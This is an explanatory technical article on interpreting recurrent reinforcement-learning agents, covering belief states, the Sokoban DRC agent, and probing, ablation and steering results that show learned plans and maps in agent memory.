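# Interpreting a whole reinforcement learning agent across layers and timesteps, rather than only its hidden state

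## The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more reward in future. In current work, the agent is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts. Nobody writes the agent's strategy down, so it can play a game very well without its designers knowing how it picks its moves. Interpretability research tries to work this out from the weights and from the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. For agents with a memory, most of this research has concentrated on the contents of the memory, known as the hidden state. But the hidden state is one of several parts of the agent, and it affects behaviour only through the other parts.

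### The loop of observation, action and reward

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the agent and its environment as exchanging signals at discrete timesteps. At each timestep the agent receives some information about its situation and selects an action. One timestep later the environment returns a reward and a new situation. The environment includes everything that the agent cannot change at will, so even a robot's motors and sensors are part of it, as is the calculation of the reward.

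Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time, and most methods discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.97, a common choice for the agents described below, a reward 50 timesteps away counts about a fifth as much as an immediate one.

The puzzle game Sokoban is a convenient example, and much of the most detailed interpretability work on agents with memory uses it. The usual version has a playable area of 8 by 8 squares with some walls, four boxes and four targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) explains that at each timestep the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Moving into a square that holds a box pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box blocks it, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. The episode ends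 when every box is on a target, or after roughly 120 timesteps. The agent receives a reward of +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and −0.01 at each timestep.

Suppose a small Sokoban level has a single box. In one row, counting from the left, square 1 is wall, the box is on square 3, the agent is on square 4 and the target is on square 5. The row above is open floor. The agent has to push the box right, so it must first get to the box's left side. The solution is up, left, left, down, right, right, which earns a total reward of 10.94. If the agent instead moved left immediately, it would push the box onto square 2, against the wall, and the level would become unsolvable because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push the box back to the right. Researchers use Sokoban to study planning because it allows mistakes like this,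 which no later move can repair.

### Why an agent needs memory

A Sokoban player receives the whole board at every timestep. Many other environments are partially observable, meaning that the observation leaves out some information. For example, a single frame of the video game Pong shows the ball's position but not its velocity. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave an agent a memory and showed it one frame at a time. They found that it combined frames to detect the velocity of objects on the screen. But memory brought no systematic improvement across ten games in which they made the screen flicker.

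Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the formal version. The environment has a true state $s$, which the agent never receives. It receives an observation $o$, drawn with a probability $O(o \mid s)$ that depends on the state. The best action can then depend on the whole history of observations and past actions. That history grows without limit, but there is a summary of it that loses nothing of use: the belief, meaning the probability of each possible state given the history. The belief can be brought up to date one timestep at a time. If $b$ is the old belief, $a$ the last action and $o'$ the new observation, the new belief is

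$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. In words, carry the old belief forward through the rules of the environment, then give more weight to the states that fit the new observation.

Computing the belief exactly requires a full model of the environment, and the sum becomes impractical to compute when there are too many states. Practical agents therefore learn a substitute. A recurrent neural network keeps a fixed-size set of numbers and updates them at each timestep from their old values and the new input, just as the belief update computes a new belief from the old one and the new input. The design does not guarantee that these numbers equal the belief or have any meaning a person would recognise.

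### Encoder, recurrent core and heads

Three functions describe an agent of this kind:

$$e_t = E(x_t), \qquad h_t = F(h_{t-1}, e_t), \qquad a_t \sim P(h_t).$$

The encoder $E$ turns the raw observation $x_t$, such as a grid of pixels, into features $e_t$. It has no memory, so the same observation always produces the same features. The recurrent core $F$ combines these features with the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ to make the new hidden state $h_t$. The policy head $P$ converts $h_t$ into one score per action, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities, from which the agent draws its action $a_t$ at random. After training, researchers often have the agent take the action with the highest score instead, as Bush and colleagues did.

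Most such agents also have a value head, which predicts discounted future reward and is used mainly in training. The training algorithm makes an action more probable in similar circumstances if it turns out better than the value head predicted, and less probable if it turns out worse. In the agents described here, the value head does not feed into the policy head, so deleting the value head after training would not change the agent's actions.

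At each update, the recurrent core has to keep some old information, drop the rest and add what is new. The two most common designs do this with gates, which are multipliers that the network computes at every update from the new input and the old hidden state, using learned weights. A long short-term memory, or LSTM, has a hidden state, which other layers read, and a longer-lived cell state. A forget gate scales down each number in the old cell state, an input gate scales the new material before the network adds it, and an output gate controls how much of the result passes into the hidden state. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has only the hidden state. Its update gate sets, for each number, the mix between the old value and a newly computed candidate, and its reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state goes into computing that candidate.

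Authors use "hidden state" in two ways when describing LSTMs. Some mean the whole recurrent memory, which includes the cell state and, in a network with several recurrent layers, the stores of every layer. Others mean the output of one layer, excluding its cell state. The equation $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, e_t)$ holds only if $h_t$ has the first meaning, because it must include everything carried forward. The difference matters when comparing results, because a study of only one layer's output leaves out most of the memory.

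A transformer agent, which uses the architecture behind most large language models, keeps a record of its recent inputs instead of compressing the past into a single vector. In practice, the record consists of vectors computed from those inputs at each layer, and the attention layers retrieve what is relevant to the current timestep. Sutton and Barto describe the simplest memory of this type, a list of the last $k$ observations and actions that is updated by adding the newest entry and dropping the oldest. Because the past is stored in separate entries, a study of the agent's memory has to establish which ones each layer uses.

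Fixed-size memories are still in use. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a recurrent agent whose policy and value heads read two quantities, one intended as an estimate of the situation and the other as the uncertainty of that estimate. The designers decided in advance what this agent's memory should represent, whereas training alone determines what the memory holds in the agents that most interpretability work studies.

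### A Sokoban agent: the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM

From here on, the running example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* to test whether an agent could learn to plan without a built-in model of the game's rules or a built-in search procedure.

The encoder is a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of the image. It produces a grid of features that matches the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers for each square. The recurrent core is a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid and whose updates are convolutions, so each update to a square's memory depends on that square and its immediate neighbours.

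The agent runs its stack of three layers three times before it acts. Each run is called a tick, and three ticks make up one timestep, so the agent computes nine layers in sequence between observation and action. Each layer has its own weights and uses the same ones at every tick. The name DRC(3,3) refers to the three layers and three ticks.

The network also has three extra connections. The encoder's output goes to every layer at every tick. The top layer's output returns to the bottom layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives a summary of its own previous output, pooled over the whole board, so that information can cross the board faster than one square at a time. When Guez and colleagues removed the pooled summary, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same performance. Removing the feedback from the top layer slightly lowered the final performance.

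An output network with one layer of 256 units then produces the action probabilities and the value estimate. In the original design, this network also receives the encoder's features $e_t$ directly, so an observation can affect the action without passing through the memory. The action is therefore sampled as $a_t \sim P(h_t, e_t)$ rather than $a_t \sim P(h_t)$.

In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, memory mainly gives the agent more time to compute. A recurrent agent can store a half-finished computation and continue it at the next timestep, instead of starting over each time as an agent without memory must. Guez and colleagues tested this by making trained agents stand still for up to ten timesteps at the start of a level. The agents received no new information while they waited, but they then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

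The memory is less important on easy levels. A one-layer, one-tick version whose memory Guez and colleagues wiped at every timestep still solved around 95% of them. The full DRC(3,3) solved 99%, while a memoryless network with about 25 times as many weights solved 96%. An account of the hidden state could therefore be correct and still explain little about how the agent solves a typical easy level.

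The DRC is a design, and different groups have trained their own networks with it. Bush and colleagues studied one. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. These networks all have three layers, three ticks and 32 numbers per square in each store, but they differ in ways that matter when comparing their results.

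| | Guez and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 80 × 80 colour picture | 8 × 8 grid, one of seven codes per square | 10 × 10 picture, one coloured pixel per square |
| Cost per timestep | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Training, in timesteps | up to 2 billion | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Numbers in the whole recurrent memory | 19,200 | 12,288 | 19,200 |

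The last row counts the hidden and cell states of all three layers, which come to 192 numbers for each square of the grid. The copy with the smaller memory leaves out the wall around the board.

### The unrolled graph

A diagram of a recurrent agent usually has an arrow looping from the memory back into itself. Causes and effects are easier to trace in the unrolled graph, which has a separate copy of every layer for each timestep. For a DRC(3,3) agent and an episode of 120 timesteps, this graph contains 1,080 ConvLSTM updates, all of which use the same three sets of weights.

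Influence travels through this graph by three routes. One runs up through the layers within a timestep, from observation to encoder to recurrent core to action. In the one-box level, the target's position has to take this route to make the agent's first move up rather than left. Another runs forward through the hidden state. If the agent computes at the first timestep that it should go round the box, the hidden state can carry that result to the timesteps when the agent turns left and then down.

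The remaining route runs outside the network, through the environment. The agent moves up, the environment changes the board, and the next observation shows the agent in a different square. Moving left is now safe because the box is no longer beside the agent. The earlier action has changed which action is correct without using the memory. The board also records the agent's progress, so an agent with no memory could continue the solution from wherever it is standing.

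The move at the fifth timestep may depend on a computation at the first because the hidden state preserved the result, because earlier moves left the board in a position that influences this one, or both. Studying only $h_t$ reveals one cross-section of the graph and leaves out both the computation that produced $h_t$ and the one that turns it into an action.

Backpropagation through time, the usual method for training recurrent networks, works backwards through two of the three routes, the layers and the hidden states, to find how each weight affected the outcome. Guez and colleagues limited it to 20 timesteps. It cannot work backwards through the environment, which is not part of the network, so an action's effects on later observations influence training only through the rewards that follow.

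### Methods for studying the parts

Much interpretability work looks for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components and connections that produce a given behaviour. Most of this work uses one or more of five methods, which support different conclusions.

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a network's activations. One might record the hidden state over thousands of games and train a probe to predict whether the agent will later push a box off a given square. A linear probe computes a score $p \cdot h$, where $h$ holds the activations and $p$ the learned weights. If it predicts well, the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. That leaves open whether the probe found the answer or worked it out for itself, so Bush and colleagues compared their probes with others trained directly on the observation. Nor does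 a good score mean that the network uses the information. To test for use, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Their edit is the smallest one that raises the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary by removing its contribution and measuring what the agent can no longer do. The researcher may set an activation to zero or to its average over many games, or may cut a single connection between two components. Any of these changes may give the rest of the network values it never received in training, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) used a gentler version to study memory. They set the previous value of part of the hidden state to zero and then recomputed that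 part from the previous observation only. This removes what the component had stored over many timesteps but preserves its short-term computations.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering agents, recommends starting from two nearly identical inputs that lead to importantly different actions. The one-box level provides such a pair, since moving the target from square 5 to square 2 changes the right first move from up to left and leaves everything else the same. We can then run the agent on the original level, but replace one layer's output at one tick with its value from the altered level. If the agent goes left, that layer at that tick carries the difference that decides the move. Patching thus helps locate where in the unrolled graph a decision depends on a given fact. It is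 less informative about how the network represents the fact, because it swaps whole activations without interpreting them.

Attribution measures how much each part of a network contributed to an output on a particular input. The input to a DRC gate, for example, is a sum of terms from the encoder, a neighbouring layer and the layer's own previous hidden state, so a researcher can read off the size of each term. Where the computation is not a plain sum, a common approach is to multiply each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. This is fast enough to cover a whole network at once, but it is an approximation that holds for small changes, so researchers still need to check a large attribution with an ablation or a patch.

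The last method is to read the weights directly. A convolutional filter between two grids of activations is a small table of numbers, and sometimes inspecting it is enough to see its function, such as copying activity one square to the right. The weights are the same in every game, so a mechanism found in them is present on every level, whereas the other four methods yield results about the games on which someone tried them. However, most weights cannot be interpreted until one knows what the activations on either side of them represent, and one usually has to learn that from the other methods first.

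## What reading the hidden state has shown

Researchers have used recordings of the hidden state to recover estimates of the environment's true state, floor plans of houses, and routes the agent has not yet taken. In Sokoban, they have also changed an agent's route by editing its hidden state.

### Beliefs about the environment

Theory gives a reason to expect useful content in an agent's memory, since the belief keeps everything in the history that matters for choosing well. Let $Q(\eta, a)$ be the highest expected discounted reward that is still available after a history $\eta$ and an action $a$, and let $b(\eta)$ be the belief that the history produces. Then there is a function $\tilde{Q}$ such that

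$$Q(\eta, a) = \tilde{Q}(b(\eta), a).$$

Any given action therefore has the same value after two histories that produce the same belief. A memory that tracked the belief would be enough for optimal play, although an agent could often play optimally with less information.

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether training moves the hidden state towards the belief. They used small environments with known rules so that they could compute or approximate the belief. In one, the T-Maze, the agent walks down a long corridor to a junction with treasure on one side. Only the first observation shows which side, so the agent has to remember it until it gets there. In another, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a landscape and receives only a noisy reading of its altitude.

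They trained five types of recurrent network, including LSTMs and GRUs, and repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the hidden state $h$ and the belief $b$:

$$I(h; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h, b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right].$$

This quantity is the number of bits by which knowing one of the two reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they depend on each other in any way, including ways that a linear probe would miss.

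Mutual information and the agents' returns both rose during training. A T-Maze with a corridor of 50 squares has 102 states in which the agent can still act, and an optimal agent spends equal time in each, so the belief carries $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information, and no network below 5 bits achieved the maximum return. The correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in this maze and 0.53 to 0.60 in the four other settings.

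Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As training went on, the hidden state carried less information about these variables and more about the ones that mattered. But with four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the hidden state of a trained GRU still held more information about them than about the maze, because they varied so much.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

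Researchers can't write down the exact belief of an agent walking through a real house, but they can easily check a floor plan. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate 3D replicas of real houses without vision. At each timestep the agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point, but no information about walls or furniture. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal. Its recurrent core was a three-layer LSTM whose hidden and cell states together held 3,072 numbers.

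These agents reached the goal 95% of the time in unfamiliar houses. They spent most of each episode close to a wall. Their routes scored 63% for efficiency, where 100% would mean always reaching the goal by the shortest path. A hand-written wall-following algorithm scored 46%, even with an oracle supplying the direction to turn at each obstacle.

The agents could not do this without long-term memory. Wijmans and colleagues took a trained agent and rebuilt its memory at every timestep from only the most recent observations. The agent almost never succeeded when its memory was built from a single observation. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 timesteps, in which an agent typically travels 89 metres.

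The memory contained several kinds of spatial information. A linear probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor, and ten of the 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. A larger decoding network produced floor plans from the agent's final memory. The decoded and true plans overlapped by 32.5% on average (the area they share divided by the area that either covers), compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network moved along the same routes. The decoder filled in some of the plan from what it had learned about houses in general. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

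Wijmans and colleagues also transplanted memories between agents. When an agent reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to start from such memories. They then gave the second agent the same starting point and goal. It scored 85% for efficiency, against 63% for the first agent. The transplanted memory explains only part of that gain, because second agents that started with an empty memory also beat the first agent. Compared with an empty memory, the transplant raised the score by 13 percentage points.

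The transplanted memory helped the second agent just as much on the return journey from the goal to the start. The second agent also took shortcuts through places the first had never entered. A stored list of moves would not allow either, so the memory must hold something closer to a map. But the second agent was itself trained to use the memory, so its success does not show that the first agent used the same information in the same way.

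The decoders were much better at recovering the past than the future. They could place the agent's position 100 timesteps earlier to within about a metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from an unrelated episode. They were less accurate about detours that looped back, which suggests that the memory keeps mainly what is relevant to reaching the goal. Decoding future positions worked about ten timesteps ahead, but beyond that the decoders made large errors whenever the agent was about to double back. Wijmans and colleagues argue that one should expect this, because an agent trained to arrive quickly would not enter a dead end already recorded in its memory.

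It is unclear how far these results extend to agents that can see. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, its trained memory did better than an untrained memory on one measure of accuracy and worse on another. They suggest that blindness made the problem hard enough to force the agent to build a map. An agent with a camera can look at the room again instead of remembering it.

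### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) found that future positions were readable over a much longer range in a foraging agent. The paper introduced ForageWorld, an arena of 96 by 96 cells with a new layout in every episode. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It eats cows, which appear in scattered patches that run low as it feeds and slowly recover. Lakes provide water, and predators chase the agent when they have a clear view of it. At each timestep the agent earns 0.5 if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, minus 0.2 for each that is below. An episode normally ends when the agent dies.

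The recurrent core is a GRU with a hidden state of 512 numbers, and it was trained for 3 billion timesteps. The trained agents first explored in widening loops that returned to the starting point, then moved more directly between patches they had already found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about which patch to revisit. Agents preferred patches they had visited recently or where they had seen many cows, and they tended to avoid places where they had met predators. Many of these patches would have been out of view when the agents chose, so the choices depended on memory. Agents without a recurrent core got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

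To study the memory itself, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict where the agent had been, or would be, a given number of timesteps away. For an interval of $\Delta$ timesteps the decoder has the form

$$\hat{y}_{t+\Delta} = A_\Delta h_t + c_\Delta,$$

where $\hat{y}$ has an east–west and a north–south component and $A_\Delta$ is a table of 2 by 512 weights. They fitted it by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the result stable when some of the 512 units are inactive for a whole episode. Each decoder learned from the first three quarters of an episode and was tested on the last quarter. Because successive hidden states are very similar, a random split would have let the decoder score well by recognising near-copies of its training examples.

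The decoders outperformed the baseline for intervals of up to 50 to 100 timesteps into the past or future. The baseline came from the average distance the agent travels in the same time, which is roughly the error of guessing that it doesn't move. A single decoder worked across many different arenas. Accuracy improved as the agent's training progressed, and also when the researchers removed 90% of the network's weights during training. The decoders could predict positions relative to the starting point, but did no better than chance on positions relative to the agent's body.

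The agent had an additional output head that is important for interpreting these results. During training, this head had to report the agent's current position relative to its starting point, and the training loss included a term for its errors:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\right].$$

Here $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat{p}_t$ the reported one. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents for reward alone, without this term, decoders could recover their past and future positions no better than chance. These agents performed worse in large arenas, though not in small ones. Yet their movement patterns changed little, so exploring and revisiting did not depend on the position code decoded from agents trained with the term.

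The agent was not trained to represent its future positions, even with the extra term. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a post also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, call the ability to decode these positions a strong indicator of planning in the hidden state. They acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is planning, since an agent walking towards food may be planning a route, deciding at each moment where to go, or following a simple rule.

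But the decoding results have the same ambiguity. Suppose the hidden state contained the agent's current position and nothing about its plans. An agent near the eastern edge of a closed arena was probably further west 100 timesteps earlier and will probably be further west 100 timesteps later, because it has little room to go east and regularly returns to the centre. A linear decoder could learn this pattern from current position alone and beat a baseline that assumes the agent stays put. It would work in every arena, since they all have the same size and starting point, and about equally well for the past and the future. It would also fail without the auxiliary loss, as the ForageWorld decoders did.

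One finding fits this explanation less well. The decoders for past and future positions relied on partly different units, and the difference grew with the length of the interval. If they were all using only the current position, they would have no obvious reason to differ. The hidden state may therefore contain further information about where the agent is heading, which could be a plan or just the direction of its recent movement.

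A better baseline would help to distinguish these possibilities. It would predict the agent's future positions from its current position, its recent movements and what it can see, and researchers could then test whether the hidden state improves on those predictions. A more direct test would be to edit the hidden state so that the decoded destination changes, then see whether the agent goes to the new one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed or altered parts of the agent's design, training and environment, but report no edits to the hidden state of a running agent. ForageWorld thus provides good evidence that agents use memory to choose where to forage, but much weaker evidence that they plan their routes in advance.

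### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban, where the first evidence was behavioural. Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few timesteps before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reported the same benefit in 2024 for the network they trained, and Bush and colleagues confirmed it for theirs on medium and hard levels. We would expect this from a planner, but Bush and colleagues point out that other learned mechanisms might produce the same behaviour, so they looked for the plan itself.

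They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by those evaluations when it acts. They guessed that a Sokoban agent would store its plan square by square, and defined two concepts that give every square a label. The first, agent approach direction, is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square. The second, box push direction, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either label is "never" if the event will not happen in the rest of the episode.

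For example, in the one-box level from the previous section, the box is on square 3, the agent on square 4 and the target on square 5. The solution is up, left, left, down, right, right. At the start, the box push direction is "right" for squares 3 and 4 and "never" everywhere else. The agent will enter square 2 from above and squares 3 and 4 from the left. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after the episode ended.

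For each concept, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers in the cell state at that square. This 1x1 probe has only 160 weights. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one score for each label, then averages the five scores. A perfect score is 1.

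Depending on the layer, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for the agent's approach direction and between 0.87 and 0.93 for the box push direction. Similar probes that read the observation at the same square scored about 0.23 and 0.25. The board shows every fact needed to plan, so the difference reflects computation that the agent had already done and that a small linear model could not do itself. Probes that read a 3 by 3 patch of cell state scored only slightly better, so the agent stores most of the information about a square at the matching position in its memory.

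Across the whole board, the decoded labels usually form connected paths that link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop from tick to tick on levels designed to make the process easy to follow. Some paths grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down into a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, a longer route that left the corridor open had replaced it. Plans also changed when the researchers added a wall across the intended route mid-episode. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only some levels.

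These examples suggest a search that works from both ends, but Bush and colleagues selected them by hand. They also measured how plans develop on 1,000 ordinary levels. They made the agent stand still for five timesteps, which gave it 15 ticks of computation before its first move, and applied the probes after each tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, so the longer the agent waited, the more closely the decoded plan matched what it later did.

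Another test linked this improvement to success in the game. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, a second target at its entrance, and a second box beside that target. The obvious first move pushes the nearby box onto the entrance target, which seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three timesteps of waiting to match that. A search that spreads step by step would produce this delay. In the examples the researchers examined, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the path reached the entrance.

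During the first 50 million timesteps of training, versions of the agent with more readable plans also gained more from waiting. This is only a correlation, and many abilities improve early in training, but it agrees with the other results.

### Steering the agent by editing its plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent acts on the plan that the probes decode. A linear probe has a list of weights $w_k$ for each label $k$, and these weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Adding them to the cell state at square $(x, y)$,

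$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k,$$

makes the probe more confident that the square has label $k$.

The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each from 25 original designs and their rotations and reflections. In the first set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or long route. In the second, it can push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter route. The researchers added the "never" vector to the squares along the short route at every timestep. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent had taken that step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

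The table gives the results for each layer and the probe scores. As a control, Bush and colleagues made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's path** | | | |
| Probe score (macro F1) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Success with probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Success with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| **Box's route** | | | |
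| Probe score (macro F1) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Success with probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Success with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In layer 3, the edits redirected the agent in 98.8% of levels and the box in 80.6%. Edits with random vectors did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. Disturbing the memory is therefore sometimes enough to send the agent the long way round, but this accounts for only a small part of the effect. After an edit, new arrows also appeared in the decoded plan along the rest of the long route. The agent had apparently worked out the rest of the route from the few squares the researchers had altered.

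Probe scores for the box's route were highest in layer 2, but editing the route succeeded most often in layer 3. So the layer where a plan is easiest to read need not be the one that most influences behaviour.

Making an agent play worse may be easier than making it play better, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether edits could improve its play. They used 200 levels that the agent could not solve without extra time, all with blocked-corridor traps like those described above. Each edit added a single arrow to the agent's plan, either for the agent stepping into the corridor or for the nearby box moving out of the way. With the right choice of layer and strength, these edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. An inserted piece of plan could therefore replace some of the computation the agent would have done while waiting.

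Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a ResNet trained on Sokoban. A ResNet is a deep convolutional network with no recurrent memory, so it must work out any plan afresh from the board at every timestep. If the same kind of plan appears there, planning in Sokoban does not require a hidden state carried between timesteps, and an explanation centred on memory would leave out what the two designs have in common. Evidence outside Sokoban is more limited, with preliminary results from a simplified version of Pac-Man. Bush and colleagues leave open whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments.

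### The steps between the readings

The Sokoban results establish more than the others because they combine decoding with intervention. The agent's memory contains a plan in a known format, the plan improves with more computation, and editing it changes the agent's route in the intended way. However, the probes provide only snapshots of the plan. They do not show how the agent computes each update to the plan or how it turns the plan into a move.

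The first gap is how the agent turns the board into the beginning of a plan. Paths start at boxes and targets, so the encoder and the first layer must somehow mark these squares as starting points and walls as obstacles, but Bush and colleagues did not trace how. The same gap exists for the blind agents, where a few memory units track collisions but nobody has traced the calculation that compares the intended movement with the actual one.

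Reading the hidden state explains less about how the network updates its plan. When a path grows by one square during a tick, some weights must have copied an arrow to a neighbouring square, and something else must have stopped it at a wall. When a better route replaces a bad one, some part of the network must have detected the problem. The blocked-corridor levels suggest where this happens. In layer 2, adding the arrow for the agent entering the corridor was highly effective, while adding the arrow for moving the box aside worked no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow was more effective than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its planned routes in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3. This narrows down the location but doesn't identify the mechanism, which Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later looked for in the weights, starting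 from what they call path channels.

The last step to explain inside the network is how the plan becomes an action. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent also stores its plan as an ordered list of moves. They trained linear probes on the entire cell state of a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten timesteps later. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the 1x1 probes, but did only a little better than probes that read the observation. The plan is therefore spatial, with little direct information about timing. Its arrows may show four boxes to push and several paths to walk, without showing which comes first. At every timestep, the rest of the network has to find the agent on the board, select the arrow that applies now and convert it into one of the available actions. The network then has to update the plan when the next observation shows a slightly different board.

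## Why the hidden state alone does not explain behaviour

Mathematically, the hidden state already holds everything the agent has kept from its past, but that is not enough to show that these missing steps are secondary.

### The case for studying only the hidden state

If the policy head receives nothing but $h_t$, the past can influence the action only through $h_t$. Any two histories that produce the same hidden state also produce the same action probabilities:

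$$\Pr(a_t \mid h_t, \text{history}) = \Pr(a_t \mid h_t).$$

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives the conditions under which a memory can replace the history in a POMDP, the formal model of a partially observable environment. It must be possible to predict both the reward of each action and the memory's next value as well from the memory as from the full history. An agent with such a memory can plan optimally without the history. The belief, which Lambrechts and colleagues found partly encoded in trained hidden states, meets both conditions.

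*Informed POMDP* (2023) gives a result that applies directly to trained agents. Let $f$ be the function that turns a history into a memory, $g$ the function that turns the memory into action probabilities, and $J$ the expected return. The memory is sufficient for optimal control if

$$\max_g J(g \circ f) = \max_\eta J(\eta),$$

where $\eta$ ranges over all policies that can use the full history. In words, some head could achieve the best possible return from this memory. If an agent plays optimally, its own head is an example, so its memory must be sufficient. A researcher with an optimal agent therefore knows, before training a single probe, that its memory lacks nothing it needs.

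This is a good reason to examine the hidden state. But the definition takes the maximum over all possible heads, so it does not describe the agent's own head. It also places no restriction on how $f$ works. A list of every past observation and action is sufficient too, but it does not explain the agent's choices.

Even if the hidden state is a complete summary of the past, it may not show whether the agent uses a given piece of information, how the agent computed that information, how the heads turn it into an action, or what affects the action without passing through the hidden state.

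### A cue stored twice

The T-Maze is simple enough to show these gaps exactly. Let the cue in the first observation be $c_1 = +1$ if the treasure is on the left and $c_1 = -1$ if it is on the right, with $c_t = 0$ at every later timestep. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the corridor carries the agent forward, so that its only decision is which way to turn. Its memory has two units, $m$ and $n$, which start at zero and follow the same rule:

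$$m_t = m_{t-1} + c_t, \qquad n_t = n_{t-1} + c_t.$$

The policy head computes $z = n_t$ and turns left if $z$ is positive and right if it is negative.

Both units hold the cue until the agent reaches the junction. A probe on $m$ predicts the agent's turn with 100% accuracy, yet setting $m$ to zero changes no action, because neither the head nor $n$ takes it as input. Setting $n$ to zero leaves the agent with no preference.

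Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, give a procedure for finding units like $m$ in simple recurrent networks. It starts with the units that feed the output, adds every unit that feeds one of those, and repeats until there are none left to add. Deleting the remaining units leaves the behaviour unchanged. But trained networks rarely have connections of exactly zero, so researchers usually have to measure whether a unit matters.

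*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that starting a navigation agent with a hidden state from a converged run cut its usual convergence time from about 250 steps to 50. The benefit vanished when the researchers randomised the directions that a correlation analysis had ranked highest. The uncorrelated directions were irrelevant to the task.

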